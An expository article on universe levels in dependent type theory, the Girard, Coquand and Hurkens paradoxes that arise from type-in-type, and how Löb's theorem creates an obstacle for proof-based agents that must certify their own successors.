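# Universe levels in type theory and agents that reason about themselves

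## Types, proofs and the problem of trusting one's own reasoning

Type theory is a branch of logic and computer science that studies formal languages in which every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers". In 1971, the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf began developing one such language, intuitionistic type theory, as a foundation for constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must give a way to compute it. Variants and relatives of his theory underlie proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Lean, which are programs that check mathematical proofs people write in them.

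A universe is a type whose elements are themselves types. A universe that contains every type, including itself, makes the theory contradictory. In 1972 Martin-Löf therefore introduced a single universe of "small" types that does not contain itself. In 1975 he extended it to a sequence of levels, U₀ : U₁ : U₂ : …, where each universe is an element of the next and none is an element of itself.

A computer program that reasons about its own reasoning faces a different limit. If it acts on formal proofs, it would benefit from a proof that they are reliable, but theorems of Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) show that no consistent theory of ordinary strength can prove its own proofs reliable. This limit matters most for a program that can rewrite itself, because it must judge the reasoning of the version it is about to become.

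### Types, terms and a program that is a proof

Terms are expressions that stand for individual things, and "a : A" means that the term a has type A. For example, "3 : ℕ" means that 3 has type ℕ, the type of natural numbers. A function from A to B has type A → B.

Types can also depend on terms. Write ℕⁿ for the type of lists of exactly n numbers. Then ℕ² and ℕ³ are different types, and the value of n settles which one is meant. Now take the function that accepts a number n and returns a list of n zeros. Its output has type ℕ² for the input 2 and ℕ³ for the input 3, so no type of the form A → B fits it. Its type is the dependent function type Πn:ℕ. ℕⁿ. In general, Πx:A. B is the type of functions f such that, for every a : A, the value f a has type B[x := a], which is B with a in place of x. Two rules do most of the work:

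- If b has type B whenever x has type A, then λx. b, the function that sends x to b, has type Πx:A. B.
- If f has type Πx:A. B and a has type A, then f a has type B[x := a].

Where B does not mention x, the Π type is just A → B.

These are also rules of logic. Haskell Curry found the correspondence for propositional logic, and William Howard and Nicolaas de Bruijn extended it to "for every" and "there exists". It treats a proposition as the type of its proofs, so a proof of "A implies B" is a function of type A → B, which turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) sets out the whole correspondence, which runs as follows.

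| Proposition | Type | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B | A → B | a function from proofs of A to proofs of B |
| A and B | A × B | a proof of A paired with a proof of B |
| A or B | A + B | a proof of one of them, with a label for which |
| for every x in A, B | Πx:A. B | a function that sends each a to a proof of B for that a |
| there is an x in A such that B | Σx:A. B | some a paired with a proof of B for that a |
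| falsehood | ⊥, the empty type | nothing: ⊥ has no elements |

Division with remainder makes a good small example. The theorem is that for all numbers m and n, if m > 0, there are a quotient q and a remainder r with mq + r = n and m > r. As a type it reads

Πm:ℕ. Πn:ℕ. (m > 0) → Σq:ℕ. Σr:ℕ. (mq + r = n) × (m > r).

A term of this type is a program that takes m, n and a proof that m > 0, and returns q, r and two further proofs. Given m = 3 and n = 17, it returns q = 5 and r = 2, with proofs that 3·5 + 2 = 17 and 3 > 2. One can write it by recursion on n. For n = 0, it returns q = 0 and r = 0, and reuses the input proof of m > 0 as the proof of m > r. To get from n to n + 1, it adds one to r if r + 1 < m; otherwise it adds one to q and resets r to 0. This is also a proof by induction on n, since recursion and induction are a single rule in type theory.

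A machine can check such a proof mechanically by checking that the program has the type. Every program in intuitionistic type theory also terminates, and the logic depends on this. If the language accepted the definition f := f, a program that only calls itself, then f could have any type and so could prove any proposition.

A type theory is inconsistent if its empty type ⊥ has a term. From that term, the rules build a term of every other type, so every statement has a proof, and so does its negation. The problem may not be visible, because the checker still accepts some programs and rejects others, but a proof is no longer evidence that a statement is true. In *Bounded First-Class Universe Levels in Dependent Type Theory*, Chan and Weirich (2025) write that type-in-type, the rule that makes the universe of all types an element of itself, gives every type an element and makes the theory useless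 for proving.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let T be a formal theory that can do arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so "the number p codes a proof in T of φ" becomes a relation between numbers. A computer can decide whether this relation holds by checking the proof line by line. "There is a number p that codes a proof in T of φ" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, and □φ abbreviates that sentence.

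The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. It is a statement about T made from outside T, whereas □φ is a formula in the language of T that T may or may not prove. In arithmetic, ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and the consistency of T, written Con(T), is the sentence ¬□⊥, which means that T has no proof of 0 = 1.

Löb isolated three facts about □, now called the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
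- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object, and T can verify by calculation that a given finite object is a proof. D2 expresses the fact that a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of χ. D3 is D1 stated as a theorem of T. According to *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026), the conditions hold for the usual codings once T includes IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with restricted induction, and often for weaker theories too. The conditions, particularly D3, may fail in Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction.

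Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is a consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list and which can interpret a modest amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent (Łełyk and Walsh 2025, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*).

Löb's theorem is more general, and it began as the answer to a puzzle. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that is equivalent, in PA, to its own provability. Is it true? Is it provable? Löb answered that it is provable, because of a broader fact:

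**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof is based on an old argument about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence says. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) introduces the subject with this argument. The argument fails in mathematics because, as Alfred Tarski showed, the formal languages used there cannot define truth for their own sentences. They can define provability, though, and most of the argument still works when "true" is replaced with "provable".

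For any φ, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a self-referential sentence ψ, the fixed point, such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives in slightly different steps, begins by assuming that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. One half of the fixed point is T ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ). By D1, T ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
2. Two uses of D2 turn this into T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
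3. D3 gives T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. With step 2, T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
4. Here the assumption comes in. Since T ⊢ □φ → φ, step 3 yields T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is the other side of the fixed point, so T ⊢ ψ.
6. By D1, T ⊢ □ψ. With step 4, T ⊢ φ.

Steps 1 to 3 go through for every φ, true or false. The assumption enters once, at step 4, and that is enough.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is the same as ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T also proves ⊥, and T is inconsistent.

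Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true when □ stands for provability in PA. Surprisingly, the result implies that PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, in which case the implication adds nothing.

Logicians call the statement □φ → φ a reflection principle, and it comes in two main strengths. The local reflection principle for T is the collection of all sentences □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ, as *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) defines it; the word "local", according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), refers to this treatment of one proposition at a time. The uniform reflection principle covers formulas with a variable. For each formula φ(x) it includes the sentence

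∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □φ(x) means that T proves the formula with the numeral for x filled in. It licenses a step from "T proves every instance" to "every instance holds". A single sentence to the effect that every theorem of T is true would be stronger still, but as Łełyk and Walsh point out, nobody can write that sentence without adding a new symbol for truth to the language.

Consistency illustrates the gap between proving each instance of a statement and proving the general statement. If T is consistent, T proves that 1,000 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, because this takes only a finite check. The same goes for every other number. Grobner shows that T even proves the general statement that each of these instances has a proof in T. But a consistent T cannot go from there to "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", which is Con(T). Uniform reflection would allow that step. Local reflection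 also yields Con(T), through the single instance □⊥ → ⊥.

When propositions are read as types, □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X. A term of type □X → X is then an interpreter: it takes a program's syntax tree and returns the value that the program computes. Where Löb's theorem applies, it implies that a language in which every program terminates has no interpreter for itself that works at every type. Gross and colleagues mention a self-interpreter for one typed language, Fω, which they say escapes the theorem because it represents programs without a separate syntax for types.

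### An agent with successors

Suppose a program has a goal and uses T to decide what to do. For each possible action b, it searches for a proof in T that b is good, meaning that the goal comes about if the program does b. It performs an action only when it has found such a proof. This agent is very cautious, and Löb's theorem does not yet cause it a problem, because it needs proofs only about actions, not about proofs.

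One of the agent's available actions may be to write a new program, its successor, and hand over control to it. The successor may be faster or cleverer than the agent, but it too acts only on proofs in T. Before switching it on, the agent has to prove that doing so is good. It usually cannot do this by examining the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot work out in advance what they will be. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained why in an abstract included in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They called this the Vingean principle, and used the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a successor under this limitation.

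People already do something similar. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that all its moves would aim at winning.

The agent's argument for its successor would have the same general form:

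1. The successor will perform an action b only if it has proved in T that b is good.
2. For every action b, if T proves that b is good, then b is good.
3. So whatever the successor does will be good.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is an instance of uniform reflection for T, which an agent that reasons in T cannot in general prove. This limitation follows from Löb's theorem, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle.

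Adding a second agent would not help, because two programs with different theories cannot each certify the other if Gödel's theorem applies to those theories. Łełyk and Walsh explain why no circle of this kind works, however long. If T₀ proves the consistency of T₁, T₁ that of T₂, and so on back to T₀, then T₀ can combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if T₀ is consistent. An infinite sequence of theories need not return to its start, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there is a computable one in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. All the theories in it are extensions of PA with only true theorems. They also showed that if an algorithm can list a sequence of consistent extensions of PA, then PA cannot prove that each theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next.

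It is unclear how much this work applies to real machines. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the model as the best then available for reasoning abstractly about a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without mentioning proof. An earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify it in certain ways, the earlier agent does not prefer to do so. The proof-based agent is a special case, but all its assumptions are explicit, and a claim of trust is either a theorem or not.

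This case is also the closest to type theory, where self-reference led to inconsistency and universe levels removed it. A theory with type-in-type proves too much, and levels fix this by blocking some of its proofs. The agent has a different problem, because its theory, even if it is consistent, proves too little for what the agent wants to do. Can the levels that keep type theory consistent also be used to decide how far such an agent should trust its own reasoning?

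## A type of all types and the contradiction it yields (1971 to 1995)

The first version of Martin-Löf's theory, from 1971, had a single universe of all types, written Type here, that was an element of itself. This property is called type-in-type. According to *Typechecking Is Undecidable When 'Type' Is a Type* (Reinhold, 1989), Martin-Löf wanted one formal system that could express a substantial part of constructive mathematics, and he believed this one was strong enough. By 1972 the French logician Jean-Yves Girard had shown him the theory was inconsistent.

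### What a single universe makes convenient

When types are elements of Type, a program can take them as inputs and return them as outputs, as it does with numbers. For example, the function λA:Type. A × A × A takes each type to the type of triples of its elements. The function λA:Type. λx:A. x takes each type to its identity function, and has type ΠA:Type. A → A. Without a universe, each type would need its own separately written identity function.

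Since propositions are types, Type is also the type of all propositions. A property of numbers is a function of type ℕ → Type, and a statement about every property of numbers is an ordinary Π type. Many notions that other theories introduce by separate rules become definitions. Falsehood is ΠP:Type. P, the claim that every proposition has a proof. Two things x and y are equal if every property of x is a property of y. An element of A × B is a function that takes any type X and function of type A → B → X and returns an element of X. Reinhold points out that Type, as a proposition, has a proof, because Type is an element of Type.

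Reinhold worked with a version called λ∗, which is essentially the 1971 theory. It has the two Π rules given earlier, a rule that makes Πx:A. B a type, the rule Type : Type, rules for handling variables, and a conversion rule. Under the conversion rule, if a has type A, and A and B compute to the same result, then a also has type B.

The definition of falsehood as ΠP:Type. P quantifies over all of Type, which includes falsehood itself. Logicians call such a definition impredicative, and they call a universe predicative if none of its elements is defined this way.

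### The order of all orders

Girard adapted a paradox that Cesare Burali-Forti had published in 1897. Ordinal numbers measure the lengths of well-ordered sequences, which may be infinite but contain no infinite descent. They begin 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, the length of the sequence of all natural numbers, and then ω + 1. The ordinals, arranged by size, also form a well-ordered sequence, and each ordinal is the length of the part before it. If there were a set of all ordinals, the whole sequence would have a length, and this length would be an ordinal larger than every ordinal, including itself. Set theorists conclude that the ordinals do not form a set.

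This way of avoiding the contradiction is unavailable with type-in-type, because the type of all orders exists. In Reinhold's version of the argument, which follows, an order is a type together with a transitive relation "smaller than" on it.

1. A chain in an order is a non-empty collection in which every element has a smaller one. An order is well-founded if it has no chain.
2. Write A < B if some function embeds the order A into the part of B that lies below some element b of B.
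3. Let W be the type of all well-founded orders, with < as its relation. W is itself well-founded. Suppose it had a chain that started at an order Z. Each further order in the chain embeds into Z below some element, and these elements can be chosen to get smaller and smaller, so Z would have a chain too.
4. W is therefore one of its own elements.
5. Every A in W satisfies A < W. The embedding sends each a in A to the segment of A below a, and all these segments lie below A itself.
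6. In particular W < W. Then W by itself makes up a chain in W, which contradicts step 3.

Step 4 uses type-in-type. The informal argument is short, but Reinhold found the formal one too complex to do by hand and built it with a program that checks and runs typed terms.

*Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (Alonso, 2026) explains a related proof included with Rocq. The proof assumes that some type encodes every relation on every type, and derives ⊥. The obvious candidate for such a type is a record type that pairs a type with a relation on it. If a user supplies it, Rocq reports a universe inconsistency, because the record type is at a higher level than the types it can contain, and the proof requires it to contain itself.

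Martin-Löf gave up the axiom in *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types* (Martin-Löf 1972), where he thanked Girard and called the change drastic. The earlier theory had contained intuitionistic simple type theory, a logic in which one can quantify over all properties of things, all properties of those properties, and so on. The new theory did not, and he estimated that its strength was close to that of predicative analysis.

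### The paradox of trees

Thierry Coquand found a much shorter contradiction, published in 1992. It is Russell's paradox of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, with trees in place of sets. The version below follows Buchholtz's *Russell's paradox*, a short file that Agda accepts with type-in-type switched on.

Let Tree be the type with one constructor, node, which takes a type X and a function f : X → Tree and returns a tree. The elements of X label the branches at the root, and f x is the subtree at the end of branch x. *Investigating the Tarpeian rock* (Altenkirch, 2022) gives some small examples. If X is the empty type, the tree has no branches and is a single leaf. If X has one element and f sends it to the leaf, the tree has one branch that ends in a leaf. If X is the type of the two truth values, the tree has two branches.

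"s is an immediate subtree of t" is a type, defined by

s ∈ node X f := Σx:X. (s = f x).

A proof of it is a branch label x together with a proof that s is the subtree there. Write s ∉ t for (s ∈ t) → ⊥. Now define the Russell tree, whose immediate subtrees are exactly the trees that are not immediate subtrees of themselves:

R := node (Σt:Tree. t ∉ t) first.

Its branch labels are pairs (t, n), where t is a tree and n is a proof that t ∉ t. The function "first" returns t, so the branch labelled (t, n) ends in t.

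This definition is the step that uses type-in-type. The constructor node accepts only elements of Type as its X, and here X is a type built from Tree. So Tree has to be an element of Type, even though its own constructor ranges over all of Type. If node could take only types from U₀, Tree and the type of labels would both belong to U₁, and R would not type-check.

The rest is ordinary logic.

- **First half: if t ∈ R, then t ∉ t.** A proof that t ∈ R contains a label (s, n) and a proof that t = s. Here n proves s ∉ s. Replace s with t, and it proves t ∉ t.
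- **Second half: if t ∉ t, then t ∈ R.** Let n be the proof that t ∉ t. Then (t, n) is a label of R, and the subtree at that label is t.

Let t be R, and suppose h is a proof that R ∈ R. The first half turns h into a proof that R ∉ R, which is a function from proofs of R ∈ R to ⊥. Applying this function to h gives a proof of ⊥. This shows R ∉ R without any assumption, by a proof we call r. The second half turns r into a proof k that R ∈ R, so r k has type ⊥.

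The slides *Paradoxes in Type Theory* (2025) contain a variant closer to the Burali-Forti paradox. A tree is defined to be accessible if all its immediate subtrees are accessible. Every tree is accessible, by recursion on trees. But the tree `node Tree (λt. t)` has every tree as an immediate subtree, including itself, and no accessible tree can be its own immediate subtree.

Both versions use an inductive type (Tree) in addition to function types, and Buchholtz's also uses pairs and equality. Altenkirch notes that Girard's argument uses only Π types and an assumption weaker than full type-in-type, so it rules out more theories.

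### Hurkens's version

In *A simplification of Girard's paradox* (1995), Hurkens gave a short proof that also uses only function types. He built a type U with two functions that satisfy a certain equation, then proved and disproved that one element of U is well-founded. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, contains a checked version of the proof, and the definitions below are mathlib's in slightly different notation.

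Let Prop be the type of propositions, which in λ∗ can be Type itself. Write ℘X for X → Prop, so that an element p of ℘X is a property of elements of X, or equivalently a subset of X, and x ∈ p means that x has the property. An element of ℘℘X is a collection of subsets. The type U is

U := ΠX:Type. (℘℘X → X) → ℘℘X.

An element x of U takes any type X and any function f : ℘℘X → X, and returns a collection of subsets of X. Two functions go between U and ℘℘U:

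- τ : ℘℘U → U sends a collection S to the element τS that, given X and f, returns the collection of all p with {x | f (x X f) ∈ p} ∈ S.
- σ : U → ℘℘U sends x to x U τ.

The definition of σ applies x to U itself, as the input X. This is possible only if U, whose definition quantifies over all of Type, is an element of Type.

Write x′ for τ(σx), and p′ for {x | x′ ∈ p}, so that x ∈ p′ means the same as x′ ∈ p. If one unfolds σ(τS), which is (τS) U τ, one gets the equation that links the two maps:

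p ∈ σ(τS) if and only if p′ ∈ S. (E)

With σx in place of S, it says that p ∈ σ(x′) if and only if p′ ∈ σx.

We can think of σx as the collection of all subsets that contain everything below x. We write y < x if y belongs to every p in σx. A subset p is inductive if, for every x, p ∈ σx implies x ∈ p. Informally, this means that x is in p whenever everything below x is. An element is well-founded if it belongs to every inductive subset. Let ω be the collection of all inductive subsets, and let Ω := τω.

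**Ω is well-founded.** Let p be inductive. To show Ω ∈ p, it is enough to show p ∈ σΩ, which by (E) means that p′ is inductive. Suppose p′ ∈ σx. Then p ∈ σ(x′) by (E). Since p is inductive, x′ ∈ p, that is, x ∈ p′.

**Ω is not well-founded.** Let N be the set of all y for which y′ < y is false.

1. N is inductive. Suppose that N ∈ σx, and suppose that x′ < x. Then x′ is in every member of σx, so x′ ∈ N, and x″ < x′ is false. But x″ < x′ does follow from x′ < x: if p ∈ σ(x′), then p′ ∈ σx by (E), so x′ ∈ p′, so x″ ∈ p. This is a contradiction, so x′ < x is false and x ∈ N.
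2. If Ω is well-founded, it belongs to N, so Ω′ < Ω is false.
3. If Ω is well-founded, Ω′ < Ω is also true. Let p ∈ σΩ. By (E), p′ is inductive. So Ω ∈ p′, which means Ω′ ∈ p.

Lean has universe levels, so nobody can state Type : Type in it directly. The mathlib documentation page *Girard's paradox* explains the workaround. The theorem assumes an operator pi that behaves like Π over all of Type but returns a type in Type itself instead of one level up. It also assumes a way to build functions of that type, a way to apply them, and the law that applying a function computes its value. From these assumptions it derives False. Because they are assumptions of one theorem and not axioms of the library, mathlib stays consistent. The proof is terse. In *Understanding Girard's Paradox*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Andrews (2025) followed every line except the last two, which contain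 the two halves above.

Coquand's 2023 note *A variation of Reynolds-Hurkens Paradox* relates the choice of U to Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than elements. He proves that no type A can have maps intro : ℘℘A → A and match : A → ℘℘A for which match (intro S) computes to S. Such maps would fit a copy of ℘℘A inside A. Function types alone do not provide them. U satisfies only the weaker equation (E), in which σ(τS) is a distorted copy of S, and the proof of the contradiction has to work with that distortion.

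Hurkens's argument has since become a tool for people who build proof assistants. *Notes on axiomatising Hurkens's Paradox* (Spiwack, 2015) presents a general form of it in Rocq, so anyone who suspects that a new feature is inconsistent only has to use that feature to encode two suitable universes. The same Rocq file also yields ordinary theorems. For example, the law of excluded middle in Prop implies that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. If some proposition had two different proofs, they could stand for "true" and "false". Since excluded middle makes every proposition either true or false, all of Prop could then be encoded in that single proposition, which leads to the paradox.

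### λ∗, λU and λU−

Girard's and Hurkens's results also hold in systems weaker than one with the full rule Type : Type, and these systems show more exactly what goes wrong. The talk *Y is not typable in λU* (Geuvers, 2025) gives the rules of these systems. System U, or λU, has three universes: ∗, whose elements are propositions; □, whose elements are types of data; and △. ∗ : □ and □ : △, and no universe is an element of itself. A rule (s, t) permits the type Πx:A. B when A is in s and B is in t, and puts that type in t.

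| Rule | What it permits | Higher-order logic | λU− | λU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (∗, ∗) | "φ implies χ" | yes | yes | yes |
| (□, ∗) | "for every x in X, φ", for a data type X | yes | yes | yes |
| (□, □) | functions from one data type to another | yes | yes | yes |
| (△, □) | a data type that quantifies over all data types | no | yes | yes |
| (△, ∗) | "for every data type X, φ" | no | no | yes |

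λ∗ has only one universe, with ∗ : ∗ and the rule (∗, ∗), and this covers every row at once. If one replaces □ and △ with ∗ throughout a proof in λU, the result is a proof in λ∗. A contradiction in λU− is therefore one in λU and λ∗ as well, while a contradiction in λ∗ need not carry over to the other two.

Girard proved in 1972 that λU is inconsistent, which implies that λ∗ is too. In Reinhold's presentation, the comparison of orders is a proposition that quantifies over all types, which requires the rule in the last row of the table. Girard also asked whether λU− was inconsistent. In 1991, Coquand presented a proof that it is, based on John Reynolds's result that a certain polymorphic language has no model in ordinary sets. Hurkens's proof for the same system is shorter. His U uses the rule (△, □), and his argument does not use (△, ∗). Hugo Herbelin and Alexandre Miquel later found that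 a slight variation of a paradox close to Girard's can also be derived in λU−. Coquand has tried without success to adapt the paradox of trees to λU−.

A type theory can ban Type : Type and still be contradictory. Higher-order logic is enough if there is also a second universe, one level up, whose types may quantify over that whole universe. Higher-order logic is consistent alone, and so is System F, the polymorphic language that Reynolds studied, but Altenkirch describes System U, which is inconsistent, as their combination. *Paradoxes in Type Theory* lists other ways to get a contradiction. For example, a small universe may have a type of boxes that can hold a type from a larger universe and let it be recovered, which in effect embeds the larger universe in the smaller one.

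### The contradiction as a program

A proof of ⊥ is also a program. The proof from the paradox of trees was r k, where r takes a proof h of R ∈ R, extracts from h a proof that R ∉ R, and applies that proof to h. The proof stored inside k is r itself, so running r k leads back to r k, and the program loops forever.

Reinhold explains why no proof of ⊥ in λ∗ ever finishes computing. Falsehood (⊥) is the type ΠA:Type. A, so a proof of it takes an arbitrary type A and returns an element of A. A program with no computation left to do (a normal form) would have to build this element from the variable A alone, and checking every possible form shows that none has the right type. Computation never changes a program's type, so a proof of ⊥ never reaches a normal form.

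Albert Meyer and Reinhold saw in 1986 that this endless loop might be useful. Nothing in λ∗ obviously allows recursion, where a function calls itself, but a fixed-point combinator would provide it. This is a term Y such that Y f computes to the same thing as f (Y f). For example, the factorial is Y applied to the function that sends m to "on input x, return 1 if x is 0, and otherwise x times m(x − 1)". Meyer and Reinhold suggested that a modified form of Girard's proof would be such a Y, but the formal proof was too long for them to verify this.

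Howe (1987), in *The Computational Behaviour of Girard's Paradox*, built the proof in the Nuprl proof system and found that the term is not a fixed-point combinator. It has a weaker property that does nearly as well. A looping combinator is a sequence of terms L₀, L₁, L₂, … such that

Lₙ f = f (Lₙ₊₁ f) for every n.

L₀ f unfolds indefinitely to f (f (f …)), but the innermost term is different after each step.

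The construction replaces "not φ", which is φ → ⊥, with φ → A for an arbitrary type A throughout the paradox's proof, and inserts a function f : A → A at the right point in the loop. Each turn of the loop then applies f once more. When Reinhold ran his version, 970,000 steps of computation produced 69 applications of f before the machine ran out of memory. Coquand and Herbelin's *A-translation and looping combinators in pure type systems* (1994) gave the first proof without machine assistance that a large class of inconsistent type systems has looping combinators.

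The same change to Hurkens's proof gives a looping combinator small enough to study. Barthe and Coquand (2003), in *Remarks on the equational theory of non-normalizing pure type systems*, proved that it is not a fixed-point combinator but becomes one if the types written in it are deleted. The types prevent it from being one because they change with each turn of the loop, while the underlying untyped program returns to the same form.

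It is still unknown whether λU has a true fixed-point combinator, but the best-known candidates are out. In 2025, Geuvers and Verkoelen, in the abstract *Y is not typable in λU*, proved that one cannot add types to Haskell Curry's combinator

Y = λf. (λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x))

so as to make it a term of λU. The same goes for Alan Turing's combinator Θ and for Ω = (λx. x x)(λx. x x), the simplest program that loops forever. All three apply a function that contains x x to a function that contains y y, and their theorem is that no term of λU has this shape.

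The proof follows the leftmost path through a type, which goes from a function type to its input type, then to the input type of that, and so on until it reaches a type variable. If x is applied to itself, its type must have two instances, ρ₁ → ρ₂ and ρ₁, and the path is one step longer in the first. Filling in variables can lengthen the path only at its end, so x's type must quantify over the variable there at its outermost position. But x stands for the function λy. … y y …, so the leftmost path through x's type runs through y's type. Since y is also applied to itself, the same reasoning shows that the variable must be quantified at the outermost position of y's type. That position is further inside x's type, and the variable cannot be quantified in both places.

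Without its types, Hurkens's looping combinator is

L = λf. (λx. x (λp. λq. f (q p q)) x) (λy. y y),

which applies y to itself but not x, and so escapes the theorem. Geuvers lists as open whether Y, Θ or Ω has a type in λ∗.

### Type checking becomes undecidable

The looping combinators affect the type checker as well as the programs. A checker for dependent types sometimes has to run code. Suppose a function accepts only lists of type ℕ²³, and a program applies it to a list of type ℕᴹ, where M is a numerical expression. By the conversion rule, this is correct if M computes to 23, so the checker has to evaluate M. In λ∗, M may contain looping combinators, and the evaluation may never finish.

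Reinhold proved that no algorithm can type-check every program in λ∗. The proof first shows that, with looping combinators, λ∗ can express every computable function that gives an answer on all inputs. Suppose some algorithm could decide, for any terms M and N, whether M computes to the normal form N. Its running time would have some computable bound. For any decidable set of numbers, there is a term F of λ∗ that returns 1 for members and 0 for all other numbers, so one could test whether n is a member by using the algorithm to check whether F n computes to 1. Every decidable set would then be decidable within essentially the same time bound, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem: for any such bound, some decidable sets take longer. So no such algorithm exists. It follows that equality of terms in λ∗ is undecidable, and so is type checking, which depends on it.

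A reduction from the halting problem would have been more direct. Reinhold avoided it because he knew only that the looping combinator runs forever under one order of evaluation, and could not rule out that it would stop under another.

Inconsistency alone does not make type checking undecidable. Geuvers and Verkoelen point out that type checking in λU is decidable. In λU, only proofs can loop, and types never contain proofs, so the type checker's computations always terminate. λ∗ does not separate proofs from data, so its types can contain loops.

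### Why a programming language can have type-in-type

λ∗ keeps much of what matters to a programmer about types. Reinhold lists three properties: the result of a computation does not depend on the order of the steps; computation preserves types, so a program of type ℕ that finishes produces a number; and a compiler can check the types in advance and drop them before the program runs. Every proposition has a proof in λ∗, including 0 = 1, but the programs 0 and 1 still compute to different values.

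A type in such a language describes a program's result if there is one. A program of type ⊥ never returns, so it never produces an element of ⊥. General-purpose languages already allow endless loops, and a language that allows them may need little else to support type-in-type. *A construction of type: type in Martin-Löf's partial type theory with one universe* (Palmgren, 1991) builds the inconsistent 1971 theory inside a type theory with a single predicative universe and a fixed-point operator. The main new drawback is that the type checker may also run forever, but a programmer can interrupt it.

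A guarantee that holds only if there is a result is too weak for a logic, because people rely on proofs without running them to the end. The earlier theorem about division with remainder is an example. With type-in-type, if a program of that type returns q and r for some m and n, and the accompanying proofs also finish computing, then q and r are correct for that m and n. But the theorem is about all m and n, so confirming it this way would require running the program on infinitely many inputs. Checking a proof's type once should be enough, but with type-in-type a term that loops on every input passes the same check. An agent that performs an action as soon as it finds a proof that the action is good could find such a proof for any action.

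## Universes arranged in levels (from 1972)

Martin-Löf's 1972 theory had a single universe, which contained only small types, such as ℕ and ℕ → ℕ. Large types, including the universe itself, belonged to no universe. The sequence of universes introduced in 1975 contained these types too. *Type Theory with Explicit Universe Polymorphism* (Bezem, Coquand and colleagues, 2022) traces the name "universe" to Alexander Grothendieck, who used certain very large sets to express category theory in set theory.

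The idea of levels is older. Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell blamed the paradoxes of set theory on definitions that presuppose the thing they define. *Weyl's Predicative Classical Mathematics as a Logic-Enriched Type Theory* (Adams and Luo, 2008) describes the system Russell published in 1908, in which the definition of an order-0 set may quantify only over individuals, the definition of an order-1 set may also quantify over order-0 sets, and so on. If real numbers are sets of rationals, they have orders too, and at every order some bounded sets of reals lack a least upper bound. The usual development of analysis needs every bounded set to have one. Russell then added an axiom that every set has the same members as some set of order 0, which in effect allowed the circular definitions again.

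### The rules

Write Uᵢ, or U(i), for the universe at level i. The types ℕ and ⊥ are in U₀, and three rules do most of the remaining work:

- Uᵢ : Uᵢ₊₁.
- If A : Uᵢ, and B : Uⱼ whenever x : A, then Πx:A. B : U(max(i, j)).
- If A : Uᵢ, then A : Uᵢ₊₁.

For example, a property of numbers is a function of type ℕ → U₀. Since ℕ is at level 0 and U₀ is at level 1, the type ℕ → U₀ is at level 1. Bezem and colleagues mention that the real numbers are in U₁ for this reason, if one defines a real number as a property of rationals.

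The Π rule makes every universe predicative. If a type quantifies over Uᵢ, its domain A is Uᵢ, which is at level i + 1. The maximum is then at least i + 1, so this rule never puts the type in Uᵢ.

The last rule is cumulativity, which lets a type move up to a higher universe but never down to a lower one. Some systems omit it. Agda added a limited form as an option, according to *Generalized Universe Hierarchies and First-Class Universe Levels* (Kovács, 2021). Cumulativity does not automatically apply inside function types. In the system of Chan and Weirich, a function f of type U₂ → U₀ does not have type U₁ → U₁, even though it accepts every element of U₁ and returns elements of U₀, which are also in U₁. The user has to write λx:U₁. f x instead.

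The identity function shows the effect of these rules. For each i, let

Idᵢ := ΠA:Uᵢ. A → A  and  idᵢ := λA:Uᵢ. λx:A. x,

so that idᵢ has type Idᵢ. If A is in Uᵢ, so is A → A. But Idᵢ quantifies over Uᵢ, which is in Uᵢ₊₁, so Idᵢ is at level max(i + 1, i) = i + 1.

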